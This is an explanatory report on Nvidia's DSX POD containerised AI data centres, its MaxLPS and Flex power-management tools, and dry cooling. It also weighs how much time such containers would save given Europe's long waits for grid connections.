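| 250 kW | 1.75 MW | 57 | about 28,700 |

A single POD is therefore a small data centre by current standards. Nvidia aims the design at organisations that want to add hundreds of megawatts quickly. A 300-megawatt site would need about 170 to 250 PODs, and one of the EU's planned gigafactories, with 100,000 GPUs, would need almost 200.

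### Why use liquid cooling and 800 volts?

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack turns into heat. Cooling a 150-kilowatt rack with air that warms by 10 degrees Celsius on the way through would take about 12 cubic metres of air a second, which in a single cabinet means a wind of more than 30 kilometres an hour. Water could do the same job at under four litres a second, because a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same rise in temperature. Nvidia wants to keep 72 GPUs close together because copper cables can carry data only a couple of metres at the speeds the GPUs need. That leaves it little choice but to use liquid cooling.

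The high voltage solves a similar problem with electricity. Power is voltage multiplied by current, so raising the voltage reduces the current needed. Many AI racks distribute electricity internally at around 50 volts, at which a rack that uses 150 kilowatts needs 3,000 amperes and heavy copper bars to carry them. At 800 volts, the same rack needs about 190 amperes. The heat lost in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so one-sixteenth of the current produces 1/256 of the heat in the same bar. Designers can use much of that gain to make the copper thinner, which saves space and weight in a container.

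Direct current helps because it reduces the number of conversions. The grid supplies alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, while chips need direct current at about one volt. A conventional data centre may convert alternating current to direct current for its backup batteries, back to alternating current for distribution, and to direct current again in the racks. Each conversion loses some energy. With an 800-volt direct-current supply, the operator can convert the grid's current once and then only has to lower the voltage.

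The drawback is that direct current is harder to interrupt. Alternating current on a European grid falls to zero a hundred times a second, which makes it easier for a circuit breaker to stop. Direct current tends to keep flowing through the air as an arc when the breaker's contacts open, so it needs different breakers and electricians trained to work with them.

It also makes a site harder to prepare. The POD's standard input is 800 volts, so the converters have to be outside it. Even with enough power from the grid, a company with an older data centre wired for alternating current would have to buy and install conversion equipment and a cooling system large enough for more than a megawatt of heat before it could connect a POD.

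### What the 14 days cover

The 14-day installation time applies only to a prepared site. EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) calls the figure Nvidia's estimate. Nvidia made the estimate before the first scheduled deliveries, so it was not based on experience at customers' sites.

Accounts of the claim differ on where the 14 days end. In *英伟达推出DSX POD，缩短数据中心部署时间*, 郑 (2026) reports that Huang counted from the start of deployment until the data centre produces tokens. IT之家 describes the aim as shortening the time from a ready site to production work, meaning work for real users. A POD might produce its first token in a test well before its operator trusts it with that work.

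The comparison also slightly favours DSX POD, because it sets a best case of "as little as" 14 days against Nvidia's six-month figure for an ordinary project. A typical POD could take three or four weeks and Nvidia's claim would still be correct, though that would still be a large improvement on six months.

More importantly, the 14 days exclude the search for land, planning permission, the grid connection, foundations, the cooling plant and the time in the factory. Even a company with a prepared site has to wait for the manufacturer to get the parts and then assemble, test and ship the POD. If the container comes from Taiwan by sea, the voyage to northern Europe alone takes longer than the installation.

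Kerravala says AI builders worry most about the cost of hardware sitting unused while crews pull cable. But a GPU also earns nothing while it sits in a half-finished container in Taiwan. The operator gains if the factory works faster than a crew in the data hall would have, or if the manufacturer pays for the GPUs until delivery. Otherwise, some of the six months has only moved from the data hall to the factory.

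On Huang's figures, a POD that needs 1.2 megawatts would bring in about $48 million a year. If the operator could start the full five and a half months earlier and had customers waiting, the time saved would be worth about $22 million.

The claim also leaves open how many PODs a crew can install in two weeks. Suppose a 100-megawatt site receives 84 PODs, and each takes one crew 14 days. A single crew would need more than three years. Ten crews would need 18 weeks, about two months less than the conventional six months. Eighty-four crews could finish in two weeks, but the operator would struggle to find that many specialists. These numbers are too pessimistic, because real crews would not spend all 14 days on one container, but the time for one POD still can't be applied to a whole site.

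Even so, a large site would benefit from being installed in stages. With ten crews, the first ten PODs would be running after two weeks and could earn money while the crews installed the rest. Operators of conventional data centres also open them in phases, but a phase is usually a whole hall. A POD, with its own tested cooling and power, is smaller and more uniform. NVIDIA expects that its standard connections will let operators add a second row of containers with little new engineering.

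### Who will build them, and when?

Nvidia is working with 17 partners, according to ServerNews, and they plan to start deliveries worldwide in early 2027. IT之家 and ServerNews name 12 of them between them:

- Servers and electronics: Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Gigabyte, Foxconn, Pegatron, QCT (part of Quanta), Wistron and Bull.
- Power and cooling equipment: Schneider Electric, Vertiv and Eaton.

The partners do different jobs. Schneider Electric, for example, can supply the electrical and cooling systems, but a server maker has to supply the racks. ServerNews expects the partners to sell their own variants of the design, so PODs from different manufacturers may not be identical. The standard design should make it easier for a Dell POD and a Lenovo POD to share spare parts and site connections, but nobody can be sure they will until competing versions are on sale.

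Bull and Schneider Electric are French, so European companies could do part of the work. Five of the 12 companies are Taiwanese. The containers won't necessarily be assembled in the companies' home countries, and all the GPUs come from Nvidia.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer also called Hon Hai, included DSX POD in its annual technology show in Taipei on 30 October. About a quarter of the show's 321 exhibits were in a "Token Factory" zone, EconoTimes reports. Nvidia lists Foxconn as a partner through Ingrasys, a Foxconn subsidiary. Foxconn's cloud business, Visionbay.ai, plans to model its facilities on MaxLPS, Nvidia's approach to getting the most computing from a fixed supply of power.

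The exhibit shows that a large manufacturer is trying to sell the design, but not that anyone has ordered it. EconoTimes also reported in October that SWI Compute had ordered about $1 billion of Nvidia systems. That order may not include containers, because customers can still buy Nvidia's racks and install them in an ordinary hall.

The launch reports in IT之家 and ServerNews gave no price, and each manufacturer can set its own. At Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, 1.2 megawatts would cost roughly $60 million. That includes a share of the whole data centre, so the container should cost less. Factory assembly may cut labour costs, but the buyer also pays for transport and for a container strong enough to carry the racks. A POD may not be cheaper per GPU than an ordinary installation, and customers may be paying for speed instead.

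Partners can deliver only as many PODs as they can get parts for. According to ServerNews, Nvidia and its suppliers plan to expand production capacity for substrates, the layered bases that connect chips to circuit boards, 2.5-fold over three years. By 2028, they want to more than quadruple capacity for advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory into one component. Production of optical modules that sit directly beside network chips should grow fifteenfold by mid-2027 and double again by the end of 2028. These plans cover Nvidia's whole business, so a European buyer of PODs will compete for the same parts with American companies that order far more.

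### How it differs from earlier containers

Data centres in containers are an old idea. Sun Microsystems, an American computer maker, showed one in 2006. In 2020 Microsoft introduced its Azure Modular Datacenter, which has an optional satellite link, for places with little infrastructure. Amazon's cloud division introduced a modular data centre for the US Department of Defense in 2023. Nvidia acknowledges that modular data centres already exist.

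*Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026) finds that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all rely on prefabricated parts, but their products differ in how they compute, how much power they need and whom they serve. Nvidia aims at AI factories, while Microsoft and Amazon aim at the "edge", which means computing close to where people collect or use the data, such as at a military base or a mine.

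The container also serves a different purpose. Army units and disaster-relief teams use one mainly because it can go where there is no data centre, and a modest amount of ordinary computing may be enough for them. DSX POD uses a container mainly to save work on a site that has already been prepared. It needs a megawatt or more, a special power supply and a large cooling system, so it is poorly suited to remote places. Buyers will probably move it only once, from the factory to its foundations.

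Nvidia's engineers also had a harder problem, because the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack have to work together almost like one large processor, and a training run may connect many racks. Ordinary servers can work fairly independently, so a container full of them is still useful if a few fail or the connections between them are slow. Nvidia argues that putting NVL72 racks in a container therefore takes more than an enclosure, because their power, cooling and network have to work as one system, even after a long journey.

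Analysts disagree somewhat about who should buy DSX POD. ServerNews reports that IDC, a market-research firm, suggested three uses: national or "sovereign" projects that need physically separate equipment, smaller AI projects with a specialised task, and edge computing. Two of these are much smaller than the hundreds of megawatts that Nvidia has in mind. Kerravala agrees with Nvidia about the size. He thinks the best customers are operators that already have land and power but lack the time or permits for a full new building, such as telecoms companies, sovereign AI projects and GPU rental companies. He argues that gigawatt campuses will remain cheaper to build in the usual way because of their scale.

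IDC's first use is the most convincing of the three. A ministry or hospital group that wants its own GPUs could start with one POD and about a megawatt of power, without hiring a large team of specialists for a single project. Edge use is less likely, because few places outside a data centre need 504 of Nvidia's most powerful GPUs or could cool them.

Kerravala's point about buildings matters for larger buyers. The six months in Nvidia's comparison are for deploying the equipment, but a POD may also save construction time by letting an operator do without part of the hall around it. Any saving depends on whether local authorities treat a field of containers as a building, and on how much other work the site still needs.

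NVIDIA presents DSX POD as one of several options and says that ordinary on-site construction and installation remain important. A company can buy the same Vera Rubin racks without the container. For a European operator, the choice depends largely on whether installation or the wait for permits and electricity is delaying its data centre.

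## How do Nvidia's power and cooling tools fit more computing into a limited supply?

An operator that can't get a bigger grid connection can try to do more computing with the one it has. On the day of the keynote, Nvidia announced that CoreWeave, Nscale, Google Cloud and others planned to use its DSX designs for this in Europe. *Nvidia focuses on water and power consumption with DSX platform* (Gibson, 2026) describes the main tools. DSX MaxLPS distributes power among GPUs, DSX Flex lowers a site's demand when the grid is strained, and a closed-loop cooling system eliminates most water use.

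### Why part of the supply goes unused

A data centre must never draw more power than its connection allows. The simplest way to guarantee this is to reserve the maximum power each rack could need. NVIDIA puts that maximum at 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin NVL72 rack on its highest power setting. Adding 10 per cent for cooling and other overheads brings the total to 250 kilowatts.

Racks rarely draw that much power, and they rarely peak together. Suppose each of ten racks spends a fifth of its time at its peak, independently of the others. All ten would then peak at once for about three seconds a year. An operator that reserves full power for all ten pays for a connection it almost never uses in full.

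The example works less well for training, because the GPUs in a training run go through the same steps together and their power use peaks at the same time. Racks used for inference, which means running finished models, serve thousands of different users, so their peaks are more scattered. NVIDIA therefore expects less headroom from training than from inference.

### How MaxLPS moves power between GPUs

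MaxLPS uses a program to check every few seconds how much power each GPU is using. When a GPU is using less than its limit, the program lowers that limit and gives the spare power to a GPU that needs more. NVIDIA says the program sends the new limits to a management chip in each server. The program is too slow to handle spikes that last milliseconds, so the hardware and electrical protection have to handle those. The operator's existing software still controls where each job runs.

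The operator can then install more GPUs than the connection could support at full power. Nvidia's example has 400 Vera Rubin GPUs on one megawatt. At 250 kilowatts a rack, the same megawatt would support four racks, or 288 GPUs, so the gain is 39 per cent, in line with the "up to 40%" that Nvidia advertises. If all 400 GPUs ran at full power, the site would need almost 1.4 megawatts, so the operator depends on the software to limit their power use.

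NVIDIA calls this scenario illustrative and says tests on Vera Rubin are still in progress. The full gain also requires a cooling system that can work with liquid at 45 degrees Celsius, and enough floor space, cooling and network capacity for the extra racks. Developers can plan for these needs at a new site, but an older site may have spare power and no room for more GPUs.

Nvidia also claims that MaxLPS can produce the same number of tokens with up to 30 per cent less power. If that saving held at full scale, the same power supply would produce 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43 times as many tokens, so a 100-megawatt site would do the work of a 143-megawatt one. Across the 2 gigawatts of AI data centres that Europe 2031 forecasts for the end of 2026, the gain would be equivalent to an extra 860 megawatts without new grid connections.

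But the operator still has to buy the extra GPUs, so MaxLPS suits a company that has money but is short of power. A company short of money would do better to run fewer GPUs at full power. The software also lets Nvidia sell more chips for each megawatt. American operators can use it too, so Europe's share of world computing would rise only if European operators used it more than American ones.

### What the Nscale test measured

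Nscale, the data-centre developer in which Nvidia holds a stake, tried MaxLPS at its site in Iceland. Nscale has 64 Blackwell-generation GB300 NVL72 racks there. The test used only a small part of them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Says DSX Can Expand Europe's AI Capacity Within Power Limits* (2026) gives the main results, from which the figures per GPU and per joule follow:

| | Fixed allocation | MaxLPS | Change |
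|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 140 | 192 | +37% |
| Power budget | 264.4 kW | 264.4 kW | none |
| Budget per GPU | 1.89 kW | 1.38 kW | −27% |
| Measured power | 166.2 kW | 198.9 kW | +20% |
| Measured power per GPU | 1.19 kW | 1.04 kW | −13% |
| Tokens per second | 1,084,503 | 1,618,443 | +49% |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 7,746 | 8,429 | +9% |
| Tokens per joule | 6.5 | 8.1 | +25% |

At first sight this is odd. Each GPU got 27 per cent less power and produced 9 per cent more.

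The 27 per cent refers to the power budget, much of which the GPUs had not been using. With fixed allocation, they drew only 63 per cent of the power Nscale had reserved for them. MaxLPS raised that to 75 per cent, mostly by giving the unused reserve to additional GPUs. Each GPU's actual consumption fell by about 13 per cent.

The extra output per GPU comes from a change in the workload. For the larger set-up, the testers added a third "high-throughput" instance, a running copy of the model configured to produce as many tokens as possible. The existing copies produced about as much as before. If the high-throughput copies did nearly all the work, going from two to three would raise output by 50 per cent, and it rose by almost exactly that much.

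The 52 added GPUs produced about 10,300 tokens a second each, a third more than the average of the original 140. Some of the original GPUs were probably doing slower work, which lowered the average. If Nscale had kept the same mix of work, 37 per cent more GPUs would probably have produced about 37 per cent more tokens. That is still a large gain, and a better estimate of what MaxLPS achieved.

The gain may not have required moving power around. Nscale could have given all 192 GPUs a fixed limit of 1.38 kilowatts each, well above the 1.04 kilowatts they used on average. Some GPUs would have hit the limit at busy moments and slowed down, but this simpler method might have achieved much of the same gain. A third run with fixed, lower limits would have shown whether moving power was necessary.

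The larger set-up also kept some users waiting longer. With fixed allocation, the slowest 1 per cent of requests took at least 15.7 seconds to produce a first token. With MaxLPS, that threshold rose by 17 per cent, to more than 18 seconds, while the median wait changed by no more than 5 per cent. The longer delays wouldn't matter to a company processing documents overnight, but even 15.7 seconds would be far too long for a voice assistant.

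EconoTimes points out that Nscale did not test the claim of 30 per cent less power for the same work. As a rough comparison, its result of 25 per cent more tokens per joule means using 20 per cent less electricity per token. Lambda, an American company that rents out GPUs, reported a similar gain from its own trial on B200 systems. It ran 19 servers within a power budget meant for 16 and produced 24 per cent more tokens. Performance per watt improved by 23 per cent, which means about 19 per cent less power for the same output.

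Both results fall short of the 30 per cent that Nvidia describes as a maximum. Nscale's result would exceed it if "power" meant reserved power, because the power budget per token fell by 33 per cent. Reserved power matters most to an operator with a fixed grid connection, while one worried about its electricity bill will care about the power it consumes. MaxLPS made Nscale's total electricity bill larger, since the test cluster drew 20 per cent more electricity than before.

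Nscale and Lambda both earn their money by renting out Nvidia's GPUs, and no independent laboratory appears to have repeated their tests. According to Gibson's account of Nvidia's announcement, eight cloud companies, including these two, are "exploring" MaxLPS. Its power-allocation program was still in developer preview, according to NVIDIA, so customers could try it before its general release.

### How Flex lowers demand when the grid is strained

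Grids also have limits that matter for only a few hours a year. British planners must assume that a large customer will draw its full load at the worst time, such as a cold winter evening, according to Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius' *Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026). A data centre that could reliably use less power at such times might be able to connect to a grid that otherwise has no room for it.

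Nvidia's DSX Flex turns a request from the grid operator into a power target for the site to hold for a set time. MaxLPS can then lower the limits on individual GPUs until the site meets the target.

Nvidia's evidence is a five-day trial in December 2025 at Nebius' new data centre in London, on a cluster of 96 Blackwell Ultra GPUs that used about 130 kilowatts. The trial is better evidence for the idea behind Flex than for Nvidia's own program, because the controlling software was Conductor, made by the start-up Emerald AI.

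National Grid, which owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and EPRI, an American research institute, simulated a grid under strain. They sent the cluster 22 requests through an online portal, specifying how much to cut its power use, how quickly and for how long. Emerald AI did not know the requests in advance, and some gave no notice. National Grid's *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology* mentions more than 200 events, but according to the joint report these were separate power targets within the 22 requests.

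The partners based several requests on real incidents:

- During a football match between England and Germany in 2021, millions of viewers put their kettles on at about the same time, and British demand jumped by nearly a gigawatt. The cluster lowered its consumption as the replayed demand rose.
- In August 2019, after a lightning strike, a wind farm and a gas plant suddenly stopped supplying 1.38 gigawatts, and about 1.1 million customers lost power. The cluster cut its load by 30 per cent within 40 seconds of a request modelled on this event.
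- A separate surprise request asked for 40 per cent, which took about a minute.

The cluster met every target, though the British grid was not in difficulty during the trial. The amount of power was also small: 40 per cent of 130 kilowatts is 52 kilowatts, about as much as 17 kettles use. The trial showed that software can control a cluster's power quickly and precisely, but it did not show what a grid would gain from hundreds of such sites.

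### What happened to the work

The GPUs were mostly adapting existing language and image models to new tasks, a form of training. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Conductor read each job's priority from the cluster's scheduling software and slowed, paused or postponed the least important jobs first.

In a ten-hour test, the highest-priority jobs ran at 98.8 per cent of their normal speed. But the test appears to have cut power by only 10 per cent, so the result is weak evidence of how those jobs would run under a 40 per cent cut lasting several hours. Nvidia's statement that critical workloads kept running is accurate, but other users' jobs finished later. A busy cluster has no idle hours to catch up, so it permanently loses some output.

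If output falls in proportion to power, cutting power by 40 per cent for 100 hours a year would reduce annual output by less than half a per cent. An operator may readily accept that loss in order to open a year earlier.

The terms of the connection could be a bigger obstacle. Under a "non-firm" agreement in Great Britain, a customer connects sooner, but the grid operator may cut some or all of its supply when the network is under strain, usually without paying compensation. In a full cut, a data centre that can shed only 40 per cent of its demand would need batteries or generators for the rest, or would have to shut down.

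Postponing work is also harder when someone is waiting for an answer, but some requests can be moved to another site. Williams and colleagues tested this in the United States with two Oracle data centres, one in Virginia and one in Illinois, each with 80 older H100 GPUs. They limited the power of the Virginia GPUs for three hours, and software sent about a tenth of the requests to Illinois. The average wait for a first token in Virginia rose by about 30 milliseconds, too little for a user to notice. The test used requests from a benchmarking program. Real requests can move only if the second site has spare GPUs and the customer allows its data to go there, which a German hospital might not.

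Outside organisations were more involved in the trials of Conductor than in those of MaxLPS. In London, National Grid and EPRI chose the requests, and Nebius supplied readings from its own power meters to check the GPUs' figures. In an earlier trial on 256 GPUs in Phoenix, two local utilities helped set the targets, according to *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025). Still, most of the people who wrote up the London results work for Emerald AI, which sells the software.

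Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a large site. A 100-megawatt data centre uses about 770 times as much power as the London cluster, and its cooling has to adjust to every change in load. Emerald AI, Nvidia and others planned to test the method in 2026 at a site of nearly 100 megawatts in Virginia.

Lancium, an American company in which Nvidia has invested, plans to use both MaxLPS and Flex, according to Data Center Frontier's *NVIDIA Pushes DSX Deeper Into Data Center Infrastructure*. But the two tools may not suit the same work. MaxLPS can use the most spare power where GPUs answer users' requests, which are hard to postpone. Training jobs are easier to postpone but leave less power unused. A site is therefore unlikely to get 40 per cent more GPUs and also offer the grid a 40 per cent reduction in demand without disrupting its work.

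### How much water does dry cooling save?

After liquid carries heat away from the chips, the heat still has to leave the building. A conventional cooling tower removes heat by letting some water evaporate, so the operator has to keep adding water. Nvidia's design uses dry coolers, which work like large car radiators. Fans blow outside air over pipes to cool the liquid inside, which then recirculates.

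Warm liquid is easier to cool with outside air, because it loses heat only when the air is cooler than it is. On a 30-degree day, the air can cool liquid at 45 degrees but not at 20. *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (Parker, 2026) explains that Nvidia's newest servers accept coolant at up to 45 degrees.

Nvidia estimates that the design would save 54 million litres of water a day at a scale of two gigawatts, which it says is as much as 180,000 households use. Two gigawatts for 24 hours is 48 million kilowatt-hours, so the saving is about 1.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. That is physically plausible, because evaporating a litre of water absorbs roughly two-thirds of a kilowatt-hour of heat, so a cooling tower that relied on evaporation alone would need about 1.5 litres per kilowatt-hour.

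The saving is relative to conventional cooling towers, so a company that would have installed dry coolers anyway saves no water by choosing Nvidia's design. The two gigawatts are also hypothetical. A 100-megawatt site that gave up its cooling towers would save 2.7 million litres of water a day.

Parker quotes Nvidia's director of data-centre cooling as saying that the design has "zero water consumption". The October announcement is worded more cautiously: water use for cooling can fall to near zero, but some sites will need mechanical cooling in the hottest periods. Mechanical cooling means chillers, which work like refrigerators and use a lot of electricity.

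How often a site needs extra cooling depends on its climate. NVIDIA's planning guide says that a site in Ireland may need some only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year, and full mechanical cooling in the worst heat. Most European sites would be between the two, though in July those in Spain and Greece would be closer to Arizona.

Nvidia's announcement doesn't give a figure for the extra electricity, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a site has a 100-megawatt connection, and cooling and other overheads normally use 10 per cent as much electricity as computing. That leaves 91 megawatts for computing. Now suppose that on a very hot day all the heat has to go through chillers, which use one unit of electricity to remove five units of heat. The overhead rises to 30 per cent and only 77 megawatts are left, a fall of 15 per cent. If the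 chillers handle only a quarter of the heat, 87 megawatts are left.

The data centre's operator can keep power in reserve for the hottest days, which leaves it unused for the rest of the year, or fill the site with GPUs and slow them down in a heatwave. Slowing them down wastes less, but in southern Europe the hottest afternoons are also when homes and offices turn up their air conditioning, so the grid operator may ask the data centre to use less power just when its chillers need the most.

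## What delays data centres in Europe, and how much of the delay would DSX POD remove?

Getting electricity to a new data centre in Europe usually takes longer than constructing the building or installing the computers. The International Energy Agency's *Overcoming energy constraints is key to delivering on Europe's data centre goals* (2025) puts construction at one to two years and the wait for a grid connection in the EU at two to ten years. DSX POD shortens only the installation of the computers, from about six months to as little as 14 days on a prepared site.

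### From site search to first customers

A developer first looks for land with fibre, room for a substation and enough power nearby. This search is hard to time separately because it overlaps with the application for electricity. According to *Data centres and the power system* (2026), a report by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators, developers often apply in several places at once, presumably so that they can build wherever they get power first.

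The developer also needs permits for planning, construction, water use and environmental effects. The European Commission wants operators to be able to get them all in under 18 months by 2030, according to the law firm Arthur Cox, so many projects presumably wait longer now.

Designing and building a data centre takes 18 months to three years, according to Capacity's *Grid connection delays force shift to power-first data centre site selection*, an article about a 2026 industry conference. The article also reports that large transformers, which lower the grid's high voltage, now arrive five to six years after they are ordered. A developer who has not reserved a place in a factory's schedule may therefore have to wait for a transformer even where the grid has spare capacity.

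| Stage | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permits | under 18 months (EU target for 2030) | Arthur Cox |
| Grid connection | 2–10 years in the EU | IEA |
| Delivery of large transformers | 5–6 years | Capacity |
| Design and construction | 1.5–3 years | Capacity |
| Installing the computers | 6 months, or from 14 days with DSX POD | Nvidia |
| Filling the site with customers | about 1–3 years | ENTSO-E |

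These delays overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. A developer can get permits, order transformers and put up the building while waiting for a grid connection. The slowest item largely decides the opening date, and in most places where companies want to build, that is the grid connection.

### How long is the wait for power?

The IEA puts the average wait at seven to ten years in Europe's five traditional data centre hubs: Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin. The Star's *Poor grid planning could shift Europe's data centre geography, report says* (2025), which covers a study by the energy think tank Ember, gives the same average and a maximum of 13 years. Euronews also reports both numbers. The figures match so exactly that they probably share a source, so they do not confirm one another.

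Other estimates differ. Hale (2026), in *European data center builders could be waiting six years to get connected*, gives a shorter wait, while Capacity reports seven to fifteen years, counted from the start of planning. Conditions also vary among the five cities:

- **Frankfurt:** Grid operators have in effect barred new data centres until at least 2030, according to Ember's *Grids for data centres*.
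- **Amsterdam:** Ember reports the same restriction for the whole of the Netherlands.
- **Dublin:** Ireland imposed a de facto moratorium until 2028. In December 2025 the Irish regulator published conditions for new connections. ENTSO-E reports that a data centre must have enough generation on site to cover its full demand, and new renewable generation to cover 80 per cent of the energy it uses.
- **London:** The average of seven to ten years includes London. The Essex site that Microsoft abandoned in October could not get power until after 2030.
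- **Paris:** Ember considers the French grid relatively unconstrained, so the average for the five cities probably overstates the wait here.

Italy takes about three years, The Star reports. Ember says the Nordic countries have some of the least congested grids in Europe, so they should be towards the short end of the IEA's range. Denmark's grid operator was building high-voltage substations for data centres as early as 2017, and capacity there grew by 26 per cent a year for five years. Ember expected growth to slow to 12 per cent because the grid was filling up in key areas.

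By November 2026 the Nordic advantage looked less secure. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* found that planned projects in Denmark and Finland far exceed what their grids can now support and that not all will go ahead, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026). 金融界's *IEA拉响能源“需求警报* (2026), a Chinese account of the same outlook, reports that fewer than 100 projects would need as much power as Britain uses at its peak.

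Developers who cannot get a grid connection in one country tend to apply in another. Ember describes a surge of applications for very large connections in Belgium, apparently from companies that had given up on the Netherlands and Germany. A grid that has spare capacity now may therefore become congested before a new data centre is built.

### Why the grid is slow

Most of Europe has enough power stations for its data centres, according to ENTSO-E, though Ireland is already an exception. The difficulty is getting the electricity to a particular site. Power lines and transformers can safely carry only a limited amount, and grid operators usually need several years to plan and build more.

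Data centres make this harder because they are built close together. Ember reports that in 2023 they used 33 to 42 per cent of the electricity in Amsterdam, London and Frankfurt, and almost 80 per cent in Dublin. New ones are also much larger. The average application in Italy is for more than 140 megawatts. According to the IEA, planned sites are over three times the average size of existing ones in the Netherlands, and seven times the average in Spain.

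Many of the applications will never become data centres. If a developer applies in four places and builds in one, the grid operators still have to study the other three requests and may reserve capacity for them. ENTSO-E says some developers also keep their places in the queue long after they could realistically build.

The real demand is uncertain. In 2025 the IEA calculated that the announced projects would add 130 per cent to Europe's data-centre capacity, but expected growth of only 70 per cent between 2024 and 2030. Schmidt and Joyner (2026), in *Europe’s data centre plans could hike electricity use tenfold, erasing renewable gains*, estimate that thousands of planned projects would lead to a far larger increase. If a grid operator built for all of those plans, households and other companies would probably pay for lines that nobody needed.

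Data-centre operators blame the grid for delays more than anything else. In a survey by their European trade association, which ENTSO-E cites, 76 per cent called access to power their biggest challenge for the next three years. Permits and regulatory compliance were each cited by just over a third. BusinessGreen's *70 per cent of data centre operators claim grid access limiting expansion* (2026) reports a similar result. Companies have an interest in blaming others for their delays, but the grid operators largely agree with them.

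An executive at Amazon's cloud division told ITPro that it wants to expand within two years, but a grid connection can take up to seven. She said the promised connection dates keep slipping, in a growing number of countries. According to ITPro, Amazon also reportedly dropped plans for a server-rack plant in Ballycoolin, Ireland, because of a lack of power. Moving work from the data hall to a factory helps only if the factory can get a grid connection too.

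### Electricity prices, money and customers

Power in Europe is expensive as well as slow to obtain. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that EU companies paid two to three times as much for electricity as US companies. Prices vary widely within Europe, and Ember lists low prices among the Nordic countries' attractions.

The gap in electricity prices is small compared with the revenue Huang expects from an AI data centre. A one-gigawatt site running at full power uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If electricity were 8 cents per kilowatt-hour in America and 20 cents in Europe, the European site would pay about $1.05 billion more a year. That is 2.6 per cent of the $40 billion a year that Huang says such a site should earn, or about 5 per cent if it earns half that. On his figures, opening five and a half months late would postpone about $18 billion in revenue.

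An ordinary data centre has cheaper equipment and earns less per megawatt, so electricity prices matter more to it. ENTSO-E estimates that energy makes up about half of a data centre's running costs. According to interface, quoted by Euronews, companies have recently started to delay large projects or move them elsewhere because of energy prices as well as grid connections. High prices probably drive more projects out of Europe than they delay.

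The EU wants to triple its data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026) puts the cost at about €200 billion, most of it private money. ENTSO-E counted about 9.9 gigawatts of capacity in the EU, measured as the power available to computers, so tripling it would add nearly 20 gigawatts at about €10 billion per gigawatt. Huang says an AI factory costs $50 billion per gigawatt, so the €200 billion probably covers buildings, power and cooling, but not many GPUs.

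Lenders also need to know when a site will start to earn money, which is impossible while its grid connection date keeps moving. Some of the apparent shortage of finance is therefore caused by grid delays.

Customers may come slowly even after a site opens. ENTSO-E reports that a data centre rented to many small tenants takes two to three years to let 80 or 90 per cent of its space. A site with one very large tenant may be more than half full almost at once and fully committed in about a year. Those large tenants are mostly big cloud companies, which ENTSO-E expects to lease 60 to 70 per cent of Europe's rented capacity by 2030. A smaller operator that saved five and a half months on installation could still need two years to find tenants.

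### How much time would DSX POD save?

On Nvidia's figures, DSX POD saves at most 5.5 months of a six-month installation. If W is the number of months before installation can start, the share of the total that it saves is:

5.5 ÷ (W + 6)

With a wait of 60 months the answer is 8 per cent. At a prepared site W is zero and the answer is 92 per cent. The waits reported for real places give these results:

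| Site | Wait before installation | Time saved | Source for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the five main cities, worst case | 13 years | 3% | The Star |
| One of the five main cities, average | 7–10 years | 4–6% | IEA |
| Shorter estimate for Europe | 6 years | 7% | Hale |
| Italy | 3 years | 13% | The Star |
| Power available, data hall still to build | 1–2 years | 18–31% | IEA |
| Prepared site | none | 92% | Nvidia |

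So DSX POD would save less than a tenth of the time for most new sites in the big European markets. The saving may be even smaller, because the formula assumes that installation can't start until the power arrives. If the hall is ready two years before the connection, an ordinary crew can fit the racks, pipes and cables in the meantime. Only the tests at higher power have to wait, so the container saves much less than 5.5 months.

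Operators have a good reason not to install so early, because GPUs lose value while they sit unused. With DSX POD, an operator could wait until the connection date was nearly certain before ordering, and might get a newer generation of chips. That would improve the purchase, but the data centre would open at about the same time.

The percentage of time saved is also a poor guide to the financial benefit. An operator who opens 5.5 months sooner earns 5.5 months of extra revenue, whether the earlier wait was one year or ten. A company that has waited seven years for power may be especially keen to avoid another half-year's delay, and could sensibly pay extra for DSX POD even if it shortened the project by only 6 per cent.

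Nvidia's case is stronger where a site has power but no building. Suppose a conventional hall takes 18 months to build and six to equip, while containers take ten months of ground preparation and half a month to install. The total falls from 24 months to 10.5, or by 56 per cent. Most of that saving comes from not building a hall, which the local authority would have to allow.

Containers could also help with uncertain grid connection dates, a benefit the formula leaves out. A developer that has applied for connections in Milan, Madrid and Copenhagen doesn't know which grid operator will deliver first. Racks in a finished hall are hard to move, but a manufacturer can send a container to whichever site gets power first. That site would need its foundations, cooling and converters ready, so the developer would have to prepare more than one site.

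ENTSO-E reports that some grid operators increase a customer's supply in steps over several years. A POD needs 1.2 to 1.75 megawatts by the earlier rough estimates, so a first step of 10 megawatts would power five to eight. The data centre operator could order more PODs for each later step instead of equipping a large hall that it could not yet power.

Predictable installation also has some value to lenders, but it removes only a few months of uncertainty from a project whose connection date may be uncertain by years. The shortage of skilled installers could become more important if Europe triples its capacity, because many sites would need the same electricians and pipefitters at about the same time. An installation that now takes six months could then take nine, and a factory that keeps one trained crew busy all year would save more than Nvidia's comparison suggests.

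### Which sites already have power?

The best candidates for DSX POD are data centres that use less electricity than they have contracted for. ENTSO-E gives the example of a site that contracts for 50 megawatts but uses only 20 to 30 for a long time. The remaining 20 to 30 megawatts could power 11 to 25 PODs, or roughly 5,500 to 12,600 GPUs. That would be one of the larger AI installations in Europe, and it would not need a new grid connection.

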